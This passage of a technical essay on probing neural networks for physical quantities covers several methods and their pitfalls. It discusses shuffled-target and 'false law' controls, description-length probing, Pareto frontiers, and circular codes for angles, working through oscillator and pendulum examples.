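Each test set had only 17 objects, a fifth of the 85, so scores of 0.82 and 0.88 mean 14 and 15 correct objects. The real and control probes differed by less than two objects on every model, so they were effectively tied. One object changes the score by about 0.06, so the threshold of 0.05 is too low for a narrow pass to mean much.

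Nadaf's control measures something different from Hewitt and Liang's because its test objects are new. A probe cannot have memorised their random colours, so its control score reflects only how frequent the labels are and how lenient the scoring is. The same applies to a control on physical states, because they practically never repeat.

### Shuffled energies

The obvious control for energy is to shuffle the energies, so that each state receives the energy of another state chosen at random. Let f be a probe's prediction for a held-out state and E′ the shuffled energy of that state. Since E′ is independent of the activations, it is also independent of f, and the average squared error is

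⟨(E′ − f)²⟩ = Var(E) + ⟨(f − ⟨E⟩)²⟩

The last term cannot be negative, so a probe of any size has an error of at least Var(E) and an R² of at most 0, except by chance. A probe that predicts the mean scores 0.

Selectivity then equals the raw score. On network A, which stores only x and v, an MLP probe scores about 1 for the real energy and 0 for the shuffled one, so its selectivity is about 1. The probe computed the energy from x and v, so it is wrong here to conclude that the representation genuinely encodes the energy, which is the usual interpretation of such a result and the one Barez and colleagues give. The probe's failure on shuffled energies shows only that it cannot predict random numbers, which it does not need to do to add two squares.

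Making the control task learnable would not reveal that a probe computes the energy itself. A researcher could divide the plane of x and v into several hundred cells and give each cell a fixed random energy. Held-out states would then fall in cells seen in training, just as held-out sentences contain words seen in training. But an MLP probe with 60 hidden units, enough to compute x² and v², could not fit hundreds of unrelated values. It would therefore score low on the control task and have high selectivity, even though it was computing the energy.

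Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, use shuffled targets only as a reference point for probe error. They study networks that predict the motion of a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a two-jointed arm. Their control probe is trained to predict shuffled targets from the simulator's true state, so the same control applies to every network. In most cases, the error of the real probes was 0 to 7% of the control's for positions and 3 to 22% for velocities. Dividing by the control's error puts different units on a common scale, but the control never receives a network's activations, so it cannot show what a probe does with them. In a separate simulation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider applied a fixed, invertible nonlinear map to the state of the cart and pole. A linear probe recovered the original state poorly from the output, but an MLP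 probe recovered it perfectly.

### What shuffling does catch

Shuffled targets are useful for finding faults in the experiment. One of these is overfitting. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of cities from language models' representations of their names. For the control they randomly permuted the coordinates, retrained the probe, and averaged the error over ten such trials. They then divided the errors instead of subtracting scores:

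error reduction = 1 − (error on real targets) / (error on permuted targets)

If the errors are mean squared errors and the control probe predicts the mean, the error reduction is R², because its denominator is the variance. Liétard and colleagues measured errors in kilometres. The figures below are for BERT.

| Probe | Real coordinates | Permuted coordinates | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso (linear, with a penalty on weights) | 3,780 km | 6,920 km | 0.454 |
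| MLP | 4,195 km | 8,057 km | 0.479 |

The linear probe was more accurate, but the MLP probe had the better error reduction because it did much worse on the permuted coordinates. The same reversal occurs for all five transformer models in the study. The MLP probes probably fitted noise in the permuted data.

When targets do not recur, overfitting therefore lowers the control score and raises selectivity, the opposite of its effect in Hewitt and Liang's task. An example is a linear probe on 64 independent, normally distributed activations, fitted by ordinary least squares to shuffled energies. Its expected R² on held-out data is about −0.07 with 1,000 training examples and about −1.9 with 100. If one of the activations is the energy itself, the probe's real score is 1 in both cases, so its selectivity with 100 examples is 2.9, although a perfect score is only 1. A control score far below 0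 is a useful sign of overfitting, but it should not be subtracted from the real score.

Shuffling can also reveal leakage between training and test data, provided the researcher shuffles energies between whole trajectories. Suppose that snapshots of each oscillator trajectory end up in both the training and the test data. Shuffling the energies one snapshot at a time breaks the link between snapshots of the same trajectory, so the control scores about 0 and the leak goes unnoticed. Giving each whole trajectory the energy of another preserves that link. If the snapshots are closely spaced, a probe that copies the energy of the nearest training state will then usually copy it from the same trajectory and score well above 0 on the control. Once every trajectory is entirely in either the training or the test data, the control score falls to 0 or below.

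*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels by whole sequence for networks trained on small logical tasks. On the parity task, the control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% baseline, while the real probes reached almost 100%. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles only the training labels and scores the probe on the true test labels. This checks whether label balance or the fitting procedure could explain a good score.

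Some controls target a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into a run where it answers directly. They trained a probe to predict which activations would produce the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting only position. They therefore trained one control on random labels fixed for each position, and another on real labels shuffled among activations at the same position. On the LLaMA model, the real probe had an average AUROC of 0.836 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.615 and 0.552 for the controls.

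An oscillator with friction offers a similar shortcut. Its energy falls over time, so a probe could estimate it from elapsed time. Shuffling energies among states recorded at the same time would show how much of the score this shortcut explains. *Excess Separability* (2026) probes language models for signs that they trained on test questions. It likewise supplements random labels with the strongest classifier it can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

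### Matched false laws

The relevant shortcut for an energy probe is to calculate energy from the state with a short formula, so a suitable control would use other formulas that are just as easy to calculate. No published study seems to have used such a control in this form, so what follows is a proposal based on the argument about flexible probes.

For the oscillator, two false laws to set beside the energy E = (x² + v²)/2 are

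D = (x² − v²)/2 and P = xv

If x and v are independent standard normal variables, then E, D and P all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. They are also equally easy for an MLP probe. A probe that computes E from separate hidden units for x and v will compute D if the output weights of the v units change sign. P is the same function as D in rotated coordinates:

xv = (p² − q²)/2, where p = (x + v)/√2 and q = (x − v)/√2

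The probe's first layer can perform this rotation, so a probe with four ReLU units reaches an R² of 0.88 for any of the three laws, and one with sixty units exceeds 0.999.

The researcher trains the same kind of probe on all three and subtracts the best false-law score from the energy score. The table gives the best possible R² for each law.

| Representation | Probe | E | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
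| Network A: x and v | Linear | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network A: x and v | Quadratic or large MLP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Network B: x, v and E | Linear | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network B: x, v and E | Quadratic or large MLP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x² and v² | Linear | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three squaring units in general directions | Linear | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wide untrained ReLU layer without biases | Linear | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.884 |

An MLP probe on network A has a selectivity of 1 against shuffled energies but 0 against the false laws, because it can compute both false laws as well as the energy. Only a linear probe on network B scores higher on the energy than on the false laws, by a margin of 1.

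False laws also expose some misleading results from linear probes. The three squaring units give the energy no margin over the false laws, and the untrained ReLU layer gives it a margin of only 0.03. To derive the ReLU layer's score for D, write the state in polar coordinates, so that D = (r²/2) cos 2α. The best linear probe on this layer predicts a multiple of r cos 2α, which gives

R² = ⟨r³⟩² / (⟨r²⟩⟨r⁴⟩) = (9π/2)/(2 × 8) = 9π/32 ≈ 0.884

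The layer that stores x² and v² shows why one false law is not enough as a control. If P were the only control, the margin would be 1 and the layer would seem to encode energy in particular. Adding D shows that a probe can read the difference of the squares from this layer as easily as their sum.

Larger systems allow many more false laws. Ten particles, each held in place by its own spring, have an energy with 60 squared terms. Reversing the signs of 30 randomly chosen terms gives a false law of the same complexity, which is uncorrelated with the energy if all the terms vary equally and independently. A researcher could generate 99 such laws and rank them together with the energy by how well a linear probe recovers each one. If the layer encoded the energy no differently from the false laws, the energy would rank first about once in a hundred times.

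The method also adjusts for data that cover a narrow range. In the earlier example with x centred on 3, a linear probe on the raw x and v gets an R² of 0.9 for D and P, the same as for energy, because each law has a linear part with variance 9 and a remainder with variance 1. The margin is still 0, which is correct because the representation contains no squared terms.

False laws must differ enough from the true one over the range of the data. For an orbiting planet, where gravity varies with distance as 1/r², the natural alternatives 1/r and 1/r³ may be too similar to it. If r is spread evenly between 1 and 2, a linear function of 1/r predicts 1/r² with an R² of 0.99, so a probe could hardly tell the two apart.

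*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) makes the closest published comparison. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on planetary orbits and tested whether the networks represented the shape of the ellipse, as in Kepler's laws, or the force on the planet, as in Newton's. Networks given many past positions represented the ellipse, and networks given only the most recent ones represented the force. Both descriptions are true of the orbits, but they differ in complexity, so the comparison shows which one a network represents but does not control for what a probe can compute.

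Even in a well-designed test, equal scores for the energy and the false laws D and P would not prove that the network had never formed the energy, because it might have formed all three. D and P are "false" only in the sense that they are not conserved, and either might be useful to a network. D is the oscillator's potential energy minus its kinetic energy, which is the Lagrangian (a function from which physicists derive equations of motion) with its sign reversed. P is the rate of change of x²/2.

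Energy is conserved along a trajectory but D is not, so a thousand snapshots from ten trajectories contain ten different energies but up to a thousand values of D. The researcher should take one snapshot from each of many trajectories to give the probes equally varied targets.

Finally, some architectures make energy easier to decode even before training. Many networks normalise a layer's activations by dividing them by their root mean square. If a layer holds x, v and a constant 1, this step turns the constant into a multiple of 1/√(x² + v² + 1), which depends only on the energy. A linear probe would therefore do better on E than on D or P even in an untrained network, so a study needs to compare the margin in a trained network with the margin in its untrained copy.

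## Description length: how much work the probe had to do

Two probes can reach the same score even if one learned from ten examples and the other needed ten thousand. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure, in bits, that counts both the probe's errors and the effort of learning the probe. A probe that computes energy can take fewer bits than one that reads it out, because the formula for energy is so short. This limits a measure that otherwise seems well suited to flexible probes, since a probe that does a lot of computation should take many bits to describe.

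### Sending labels to someone who has the representations

Suppose that Alice has a set of representations h₁, …, hₙ with their labels y₁, …, yₙ, and Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives each label a probability p(yᵢ | hᵢ), the labels cost

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

A label takes one bit to send if the probe gives it a probability of 1/2, and five bits if the probability is 1/32. Without a probe, Alice and Bob can treat all K possible labels as equally likely, and sending n labels then takes n log₂ K bits.

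Bob does not have the trained probe, so Alice must send it too. The description length is the number of bits needed to send the probe, plus the number needed to send the labels given the probe. She could send all m weights θ at a fixed precision ε. If she and Bob have agreed on a prior distribution α over the weights, this takes −log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) bits, but many of them would encode digits that hardly affect the predictions.

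The variational code avoids this waste by replacing the exact weights with a probability distribution β over weights. Its length is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − ⟨Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)⟩

where the average is over weights drawn from β. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far β departs from the prior and is the cost of the probe. A weight that matters little can keep a broad distribution close to the prior, which costs almost nothing. A weight that has to be exact needs a narrow distribution and costs more. Training the probe means choosing β to minimise the sum of the two terms.

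With the online code, Alice never sends any weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights and its training procedure, and they divide the labels into blocks that end at t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. The length is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and θᵢ are the weights learned from the first tᵢ labels.

In one of Voita and Titov's experiments, the labels are grammatical tags for 950,028 words. Alice sends the first 0.1% of them, 950 tags, with the uniform code. There are 45 possible tags, so each takes about 5.5 bits and the block takes about 5,200 bits. She and Bob then each train the same probe on these 950 tags, and she uses it to send the next 950. They train again on all 1,900 tags, and she sends the next 1,900. The blocks roughly double in size each time. For the eleventh and last block, she uses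 a probe trained on the first half of the tags to send the second half. Bob can reproduce the probe at every step because he already has the labels it learned from. If the probe learns quickly, it predicts well from an early block onwards and the total code length is short.

This total implicitly includes the description length of the probe. Voita and Titov estimate that length by subtracting the number of bits needed to send the labels if Bob had the final probe from the start. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call the difference the regret and prove that if a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of its weights.

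### Random tags and untrained networks

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every word has a fixed random tag. Their probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, trained on ELMo's layers. The code lengths below are for the online code, in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
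|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First context-sensitive layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second context-sensitive layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. The variational code gave similar results. Its prior also favours removing units the probe does not need. On the first context-sensitive layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank to 55 and 35 units for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random tags.

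Voita and Titov repeated the test with ten probe designs. On the word vectors, eight of the designs were more accurate for random tags than for real ones, but all ten gave a shorter code for real tags. They conclude that researchers no longer need to search for the right probe settings. This holds for which tags get the shorter code, but the size of the difference still depends on the design. On the first context-sensitive layer, the online code for real tags stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits across the designs, while the code for random tags ranged from 477 to 790.

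They also compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. This experiment used a different probe and a larger dataset, so its code lengths cannot be compared with those in the previous table. The figures are online code lengths in kilobits, and the last two columns are for the first context-sensitive layer.

| Task | Word vectors | Random weights | Trained |
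|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Phrase types | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Semantic roles | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 60 | 65 | 51 |

For parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8% with the trained network and 95.7% with the random one, but the code for the random network was about 50% longer. Compared with the word vectors, the random layer still shortened the code by 168 kilobits and the trained layer by 270, so most of the saving came from mixing in neighbouring words, which random weights can do. For phrase types, the random layer achieved only 12% of the trained layer's saving.

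The two codes can rank the trained and random networks differently when the comparison is close. For coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing) on the second context-sensitive layer, the online code was 55 kilobits for the trained network and 65 for the random one, while the variational code was 56.8 kilobits for the trained network and 54.3 for the random one.

### A code for energy

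These codes are for labels from a fixed list, but energy is a real number, and sending a real number exactly would take infinitely many bits. Alice can instead round each energy to a multiple of some precision δ. If the probe predicts a normal distribution with mean ŷ and standard deviation σ, the probability of a rounded value is about δ times the density there, and its cost in bits is

log₂(σ√(2π)/δ) + (y − ŷ)² / (2σ² ln 2)

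When σ² equals the probe's mean squared error, the average cost per state is log₂(4.13 σ/δ).

For the oscillator with independent standard normal x and v, the energy has variance 1. With δ = 0.01, a probe that always predicts the mean requires 8.7 bits per state, while a probe with an R² of 0.99 has σ = 0.1 and requires 5.4. The saving of 3.3 bits equals ½ log₂[1/(1 − R²)].

Recording the energies to 0.001 instead of 0.01 adds 3.3 bits per state to both codes, or 33,000 bits for 10,000 states. Code lengths are therefore comparable only at the same precision. They must also come from the same data, because they grow with the number of states and the spread of their energies. When both codes use the same fine precision δ, the difference between their lengths does not depend on δ, but the ratio does. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the ratio from 1.6 to 1.4, so compression ratios are a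 poor way to report results for energy.

The baseline also depends on the shape of the distribution. In this example the energies follow an exponential distribution, and a code designed for that distribution needs 8.1 bits per state without any probe. Using the normal distribution as the uninformed baseline would exaggerate every probe's saving by 0.6 bits per state, or 6,000 bits in total.

### Forty bits against 3,400

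The cost of a probe has a simple approximation. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, give it for well-behaved models with k parameters. Beyond the cost of the data under the best-fitting parameters, a good code needs about

(k/2) log₂ n + C

bits, where C does not depend on n. The reason is that n examples usually determine a parameter only to within about 1/√n. Further digits are useless, and specifying a number to that precision takes log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits.

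Now compare two probes that both predict the oscillator's energy perfectly from 10,000 states. One is a quadratic probe on (x, v), with coefficients for 1, x, v, x², xv and v². The other is an unregularized linear probe on a layer of 512 activations, in which the finished energy lies along one direction. Its 512 weights and a constant make 513 parameters. Since log₂ 10,000 is about 13.3, the costs without C are

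quadratic probe: (6/2) × 13.3 ≈ 40 bits

linear probe: (513/2) × 13.3 ≈ 3,400 bits

Encoding the energies takes the same number of bits with both probes. A perfect probe could shrink σ towards zero, where the density formula fails, so Alice and Bob fix σ at 0.01. Each energy then takes about 1.4 bits, and all of them together take 13,900. The total code lengths differ only in the bits needed to describe the probes, and the probe that computes the law has the shorter code. A short code therefore does not show that the network has computed the energy.

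The constant C doesn't change the order here. If every weight has a normal prior with variance 1 and the activations are uncorrelated with variance 1, both description lengths roughly double, to about 80 and 6,800 bits.

A different prior nearly removes the difference. Suppose a single activation encodes the energy and nothing else, and Alice lists only the nonzero coefficients. For the linear probe, she needs 9 bits to pick one of 513 coefficients and 6.6 for its value, about 16 bits in all. For the quadratic probe, she needs 3.9 bits to pick two of six coefficients and 13.3 for their values, about 17 in all. If the energy is spread over all 512 activations, however, the linear probe has a long list of coefficients and again takes thousands of bits. Alice and Bob could even agree to use one bit to indicate whether the energy is (x² + v²)/2, in which case a probe that computes the energy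 from x and v would take only that bit to describe.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) make this objection in general terms in *Pareto Probing*. They argue that the results depend on the prior, and that a researcher can always choose one that favours particular probes. The online code has no explicit prior, but the probe's design, starting weights and training procedure play the same role.

Parameter counts are an even worse guide to the description length of MLP probes. An MLP probe with 128 hidden units on (x, v) also has 513 parameters, but the approximation does not apply to it because many different weight settings give the same function. Its description length has to be measured with a variational or online code.

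### Holding the probe family fixed

The 40-bit and 3,400-bit figures come from different representations and different families of probes. A more useful comparison keeps the family fixed and measures how many bits a trained layer saves over the raw input and over an untrained copy of the network. The table gives total code lengths for 10,000 states, in thousands of bits, including the approximate number of bits needed to describe the probe.

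| Representation | Linear probe | Quadratic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Raw x and v (also network A) | 87 | 14 |
| Eight untrained ReLU units without biases | 69 | 14 |
| Network B: x, v and E | 14 | 14 |

With linear probes, network B saves 73,000 bits over the raw input and 55,000 over the untrained units. The linear probe on 512 activations takes about 17,000 bits in total, 70,000 fewer than a linear probe on the raw input, so the 3,400 bits for its weights hardly matter. With quadratic probes, the representations differ by at most a few hundred bits, so we can't use code length to distinguish network B from network A.

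Description length distinguishes layers better than R² does when scores are close to 1. Suppose a linear probe reaches an R² of 0.999 on a wide untrained layer and 1 on the trained layer. With σ fitted to the errors on the first and fixed at 0.01 on the second, encoding the energies takes 3.7 and 1.4 bits per state, respectively. Over 10,000 states, the difference is 23,000 bits. This difference depends on the smallest σ the researcher allows, so a study should report that value along with δ.

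### Learning curves and surplus description length

A learning curve plots a probe's loss on new data against the number of training examples. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song et al., 2020) shows how several measures relate to this curve. The online code length is the area under the curve up to n examples. A held-out score is the curve's height at one dataset size, and mutual information depends on its height with unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive probe.

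Because that area depends on n, the ranking of representations can change as the dataset grows. Whitney and colleagues found this with ELMo and part-of-speech tags. With 461 examples, the word vectors had the shortest code, at 885 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) against 1,009 for the first context-sensitive layer. With 474,838 examples, the first context-sensitive layer had the shortest code, at 52,649 nats against 92,403 for the word vectors.

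They propose measuring the cost of reaching a chosen loss ε instead. If L(i) is the expected loss after i examples, the surplus description length is

SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

summed over all i. It is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at ε, and it stops growing once the probe is good enough. A simpler version, the ε sample complexity, is the number of examples needed to reach ε. If the data run out before the probe reaches ε, both measures give only a lower bound. With ε = 0.1, the surplus was 2,765 for ELMo's first context-sensitive layer, 7,070 for the second, and more than 40,883 for the word vectors.

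A similar reversal can happen with energy when we compare linear probes on the layer of 512 activations and on a single activation that stores the energy plus noise of standard deviation 0.1. The probe on the single activation learns almost at once but never needs fewer than 5.4 bits per state. Suppose that the probe on the 512 activations uses 8.7 bits per state until it has been trained on 513 states, and 1.4 after that. The noisy activation then has the shorter code up to about 940 states, and the full layer does beyond that. With ε set at 2 bits, the surplus for the noisy activation is infinite because its probe's loss never gets that low.

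Surplus description length does not solve the original problem, though, because the probe that computes the energy still has a far lower surplus than the one that reads it out. Suppose that the quadratic probe on (x, v) likewise needs 8.7 bits per state for its first six states and 1.4 afterwards. With ε at 2 bits, its surplus is 6 × 6.7, or about 40 bits, while the linear probe's is 513 × 6.7, or about 3,400. The quadratic probe's sample complexity is also lower, at about 6 states compared with 513.

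### The accuracy–complexity frontier

Pimentel and colleagues prefer to measure accuracy and complexity separately. They train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form a frontier. They summarize each frontier with one number, the Pareto hypervolume, which is the area under it up to some maximum complexity.

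For linear probes, they measure complexity by the weight matrix's rank or nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). For MLPs, they shuffle the labels and measure how accurately a probe of the same design can memorise them. Unlike Hewitt and Liang, they shuffle the labels of individual occurrences rather than whole words, and score the probe on its training data.

Counting only simplicity gave the absurd result that one-hot vectors, which only identify the word, appeared to hold more grammar than BERT. For parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity measured by the nuclear norm. On the harder task of working out the grammatical structure of whole sentences, the vectors ranked as expected. For English, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors.

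The oscillator gives a result as odd as the one for one-hot vectors. When fitted to 10,000 shuffled energies, the quadratic probe on (x, v) explains about 0.05% of their variance in the training data, and the linear probe on 512 activations explains about 5%. The quadratic probe is therefore simpler by this measure, and both probes predict the real energy perfectly. If the frontier includes both kinds of probe, the raw state ranks above the layer that stores the computed energy. If it includes only linear probes, the layer ranks higher, because no linear probe on the raw state scores above 0.

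Harder tasks help in language because a small probe cannot parse a sentence by itself. In physics, a comparable target would be a quantity with a long formula, such as the energy of many interacting particles.

### Uses since 2025

Researchers still use description-length probes, mostly on language models. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses them to help assess methods that highlight the parts of a text a model relied on. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) builds on the online code to study fine-tuning, where the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much a network has learned.

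As of October 2026, no published study seems to apply description-length probing to energy or any other real-valued physical target. Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, where they probe a small version of Chronos-Bolt, a network that forecasts time series. The inputs were pure sine waves with frequencies from 2 to 250 Hz. They divided this continuous range into bands and trained linear probes to distinguish them, so they could use the ordinary code for labels. They report the space saving, which is one minus the ratio of the online code length to the uniform code length.

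Linear probes are a sensible choice for this target because, if each sine wave and its mirror image are equally common, they can do no better than chance on the raw signal. The control task, which used uniformly random labels, does not replace a comparison with an untrained copy of Chronos.

Researchers studying physics models could compute an online code with little extra work. Zhu and colleagues, for example, trained linear and MLP probes on 50,000 representations from each environment and tested them on 5,000 more. Training the same probes on about ten growing portions of the 50,000 would give the code length. The main change would be to the first block, since a uniform code over real numbers needs a fixed range. Alice and Bob could instead agree on a normal distribution in advance and use it for every network they compare.

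## Angles and other periodic quantities stored as circles

A linear probe can fail to recover an angle even from a layer that stores it perfectly, because the angle represents a position on a circle as a single number. If a pendulum's angle θ runs from −π to π, θ is near π just short of upright and near −π just past it, so two almost identical positions have angles that differ by almost a full turn.

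### The jump at half a turn

A circular code avoids the jump by storing an angle as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle of radius one, so that nearby angles always have nearby codes. Suppose that a layer stores exactly these two numbers, that θ is uniform on (−π, π], and that a linear probe has to predict θ itself. The cosine is the same for θ and −θ, so its covariance with θ is zero. For the sine,

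Cov(θ, sin θ) = (1/2π) ∫ θ sin θ dθ = 1

where the integral runs from −π to π. The variance of sin θ is 1/2 and the variance of θ is π²/3. The best linear probe therefore predicts 2 sin θ, and its score is

R² = 1² / (½ × π²/3) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61

Its root-mean-square error is 65°. The errors are largest near the jump, where it predicts an angle of about 0 for a pendulum that is almost upright.

The score depends heavily on the range of the data. If the pendulum never swings above the horizontal, so that θ is uniform between −π/2 and π/2, a linear probe on the same code scores 96/π⁴, or about 0.986, because the sine is nearly a straight line over that range.

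An MLP probe does better than a linear probe on the full circle, but its output is continuous, so it must pass through all the values between π and −π over some short arc. If it crosses an arc of width δ in a straight line and is exact everywhere else, its R² is 1 − δ/(2π). An arc covering 1% of the circle gives an R² of 0.99, although some predictions inside the arc are wrong by nearly half a turn. The gap between the MLP and linear scores is then about 0.38, which a researcher could mistake for a sign that the layer stores the angle in a complicated form.

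### Probing for the cosine and sine

The usual remedy has three steps:

1. Fit one linear probe for cos θ and another for sin θ. Call their predictions ĉ and ŝ.
2. Convert the pair to an angle with the fixed function atan2, so that θ̂ = atan2(ŝ, ĉ).
3. Score the result by angular error, the distance between θ̂ and θ the shorter way round the circle.

The function atan2 returns the direction of the point (ĉ, ŝ) from the origin. It uses the signs of both numbers, whereas the ordinary arctangent of ŝ/ĉ gives the same answer for opposite points. The angular error can be calculated as

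error = |atan2(sin(θ̂ − θ), cos(θ̂ − θ))|

If the true angle is 179° and the prediction is −179°, the numbers differ by 358°, but the angular error is 2°. For uniformly distributed angles, a blind guess is off by 90° on average.

Angular error alone can mislead because atan2 ignores the point's distance from the origin. When ĉ and ŝ are both close to zero, the probes have recovered almost nothing, but atan2 still returns an angle. It therefore helps to report R² for the cosine and sine as well.

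### Whether atan2 reads or computes

Only the two weighted sums are fitted. The atan2 function that converts them to an angle is nonlinear, but it has no fitted parameters and is the same for every network and dataset. An MLP probe, by contrast, can learn whatever law fits its training data. This difference is a natural reply to the objection that the nonlinear conversion makes the probe compute the angle.

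The oscillator shows that this reply is incomplete. On the plot of v against x, its state is x = r cos α and v = r sin α. The angle α is the phase, which indicates how far the mass is through its cycle, and the energy is half the squared radius. Once linear probes have recovered x and v from network A, the imagined model that stores nothing else, two fixed formulas give

α = atan2(v, x)

E = (x² + v²)/2

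The formulas for the phase and the energy have no fitted parameters. If that were enough to make the phase a readout, the energy would be a readout too, and network A would count as having formed it. A fixed formula prevents the probe from learning a law, but the researcher supplies the law by choosing the formula. The false laws (x² − v²)/2 and xv could be computed just as accurately from the same two readouts. A state that lies on a circle therefore doesn't settle whether a probe reads or computes.

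A better reason for treating angles differently is that a network has no simpler way to store them than as circles. A single activation can hold the energy, as in network B, but no single activation that varies continuously can hold an angle over a full turn. Let f(θ) be such an activation and let d(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + π). Half a turn later, d has the opposite sign, so it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point, two opposite angles have the same activation.

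A network needs at least two numbers to represent an angle θ, and its cosine and sine are an obvious choice. When they lie on a circle of fixed radius, atan2 converts them to the conventional single number without losing information, so it seems reasonable to call this a readout. The network could have had a direction for energy, so the lack of one is evidence against the network, but this reasoning does not apply to θ.

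The phase in network A falls between these cases, because the radius of its circle varies. The best linear probe for cos α uses x alone and has

R² = ⟨r⟩² / ⟨r²⟩ = π/4 ≈ 0.79

if x and v are independent standard normal variables. The score for sin α is the same. The angular error is nevertheless zero after atan2, since the radius makes no difference to the direction. A layer that stored cos α and sin α themselves would have the same angular error but an R² of 1. The extra work is the division by r, which the network has done in the second case and atan2 does in the first.

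### The pendulum's energy in two sets of coordinates

How an angle is represented also affects linear probes for energy. The pendulum's energy is H = ω²/2 − g cos θ. If θ is uniform over the full circle and ω is independently normal with mean 0 and variance σ², the kinetic term has variance σ⁴/2 and the potential term has variance g²/2.

If the probe receives (θ, ω), both of its inputs are uncorrelated with the energy, because ⟨θ cos θ⟩ and ⟨ω³⟩ are zero. Its R² is 0. If it receives (cos θ, sin θ, ω), the potential term is simply a multiple of its first input, so

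R² = (g²/2) / (g²/2 + σ⁴/2) = g² / (g² + σ⁴)

This score is 0.5 when g and σ both equal 1. For a one-metre pendulum on Earth, g is about 9.8 in these units, and the score is 0.99 when σ = 1 radian per second. The kinetic term matters more when the pendulum moves faster, and the score falls to 0.54 at σ = 3.

No network was involved, so nothing had learned about energy. The probe that scores 0.99 predicts the potential energy plus a constant and gives no weight to the velocity, so it predicts the same energy for a pendulum hanging at rest as for one moving fast through its lowest point.

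A network that only copied its input would also get these scores. A researcher should therefore compute the raw-input baseline from cos θ and sin θ, even if the network receives θ. A network that forms cos θ from θ performs a nonlinear computation, but it may do so to predict the motion. A score above g²/(g² + σ⁴) would require something more, such as a term in ω².

The choice of coordinates also changes the result for polynomial probes. No polynomial in θ and ω gives the energy exactly, but a degree-2 probe on (cos θ, sin θ, ω) does, because only the velocity needs squaring.

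### Codes at higher frequencies

A network can also store an angle as (cos 2θ, sin 2θ), a point that goes round the circle twice while θ goes round once. This code can't distinguish θ from θ + π, since both give the same point. The cosine of θ has opposite signs at those two angles, so if both are equally common, the best prediction of cos θ is always zero, and no probe, linear or nonlinear, can achieve an R² above 0. The code suits an object that looks the same after half a turn, such as a plain rod. For the pendulum, it loses the potential energy, and the best nonlinear probe on (cos 2θ, sin 2θ, ω) recovers only the kinetic share of the energy's variance, σ⁴/(g² + σ⁴).

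A second frequency can restore the angle. The pair (cos 3θ, sin 3θ) leaves three possible values of θ when taken alone, but together with the first pair it leaves only one:

cos θ = cos 3θ cos 2θ + sin 3θ sin 2θ

A linear probe for cos θ still scores 0 on the four numbers, while a degree-2 polynomial probe scores 1. A linear score of 0 for cos θ can therefore mean either that the angle was lost or that it is stored at other frequencies. Researchers can find which frequencies are present by fitting linear probes for cos kθ and sin kθ with several values of k.

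Networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock face, use codes of this kind. As *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes, such networks represent a number a, modulo n, as

(cos(2πfa/n), sin(2πfa/n))

at several frequencies f. With whole numbers, a higher frequency need not lose anything. On a dial with twelve positions, f = 5 puts successive numbers five-twelfths of a turn apart and still gives twelve distinct points, while f = 2 gives only six. A linear probe for the ordinary position on the dial (f = 1) would score 0 on either code, but an MLP probe could learn to rearrange the twelve points.

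### Motion direction in V-JEPA 2

An object's direction of motion is a periodic quantity that we might expect video models to represent. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph and colleagues looked for it in V-JEPA 2, a model that learns by predicting its own representations of hidden parts of a video. They made 392 short videos of a rolling ball, with seven starting positions for each combination of eight directions and seven speeds. They averaged each layer's activations over space and time and fitted a linear probe to predict the sine and cosine of the direction angle.

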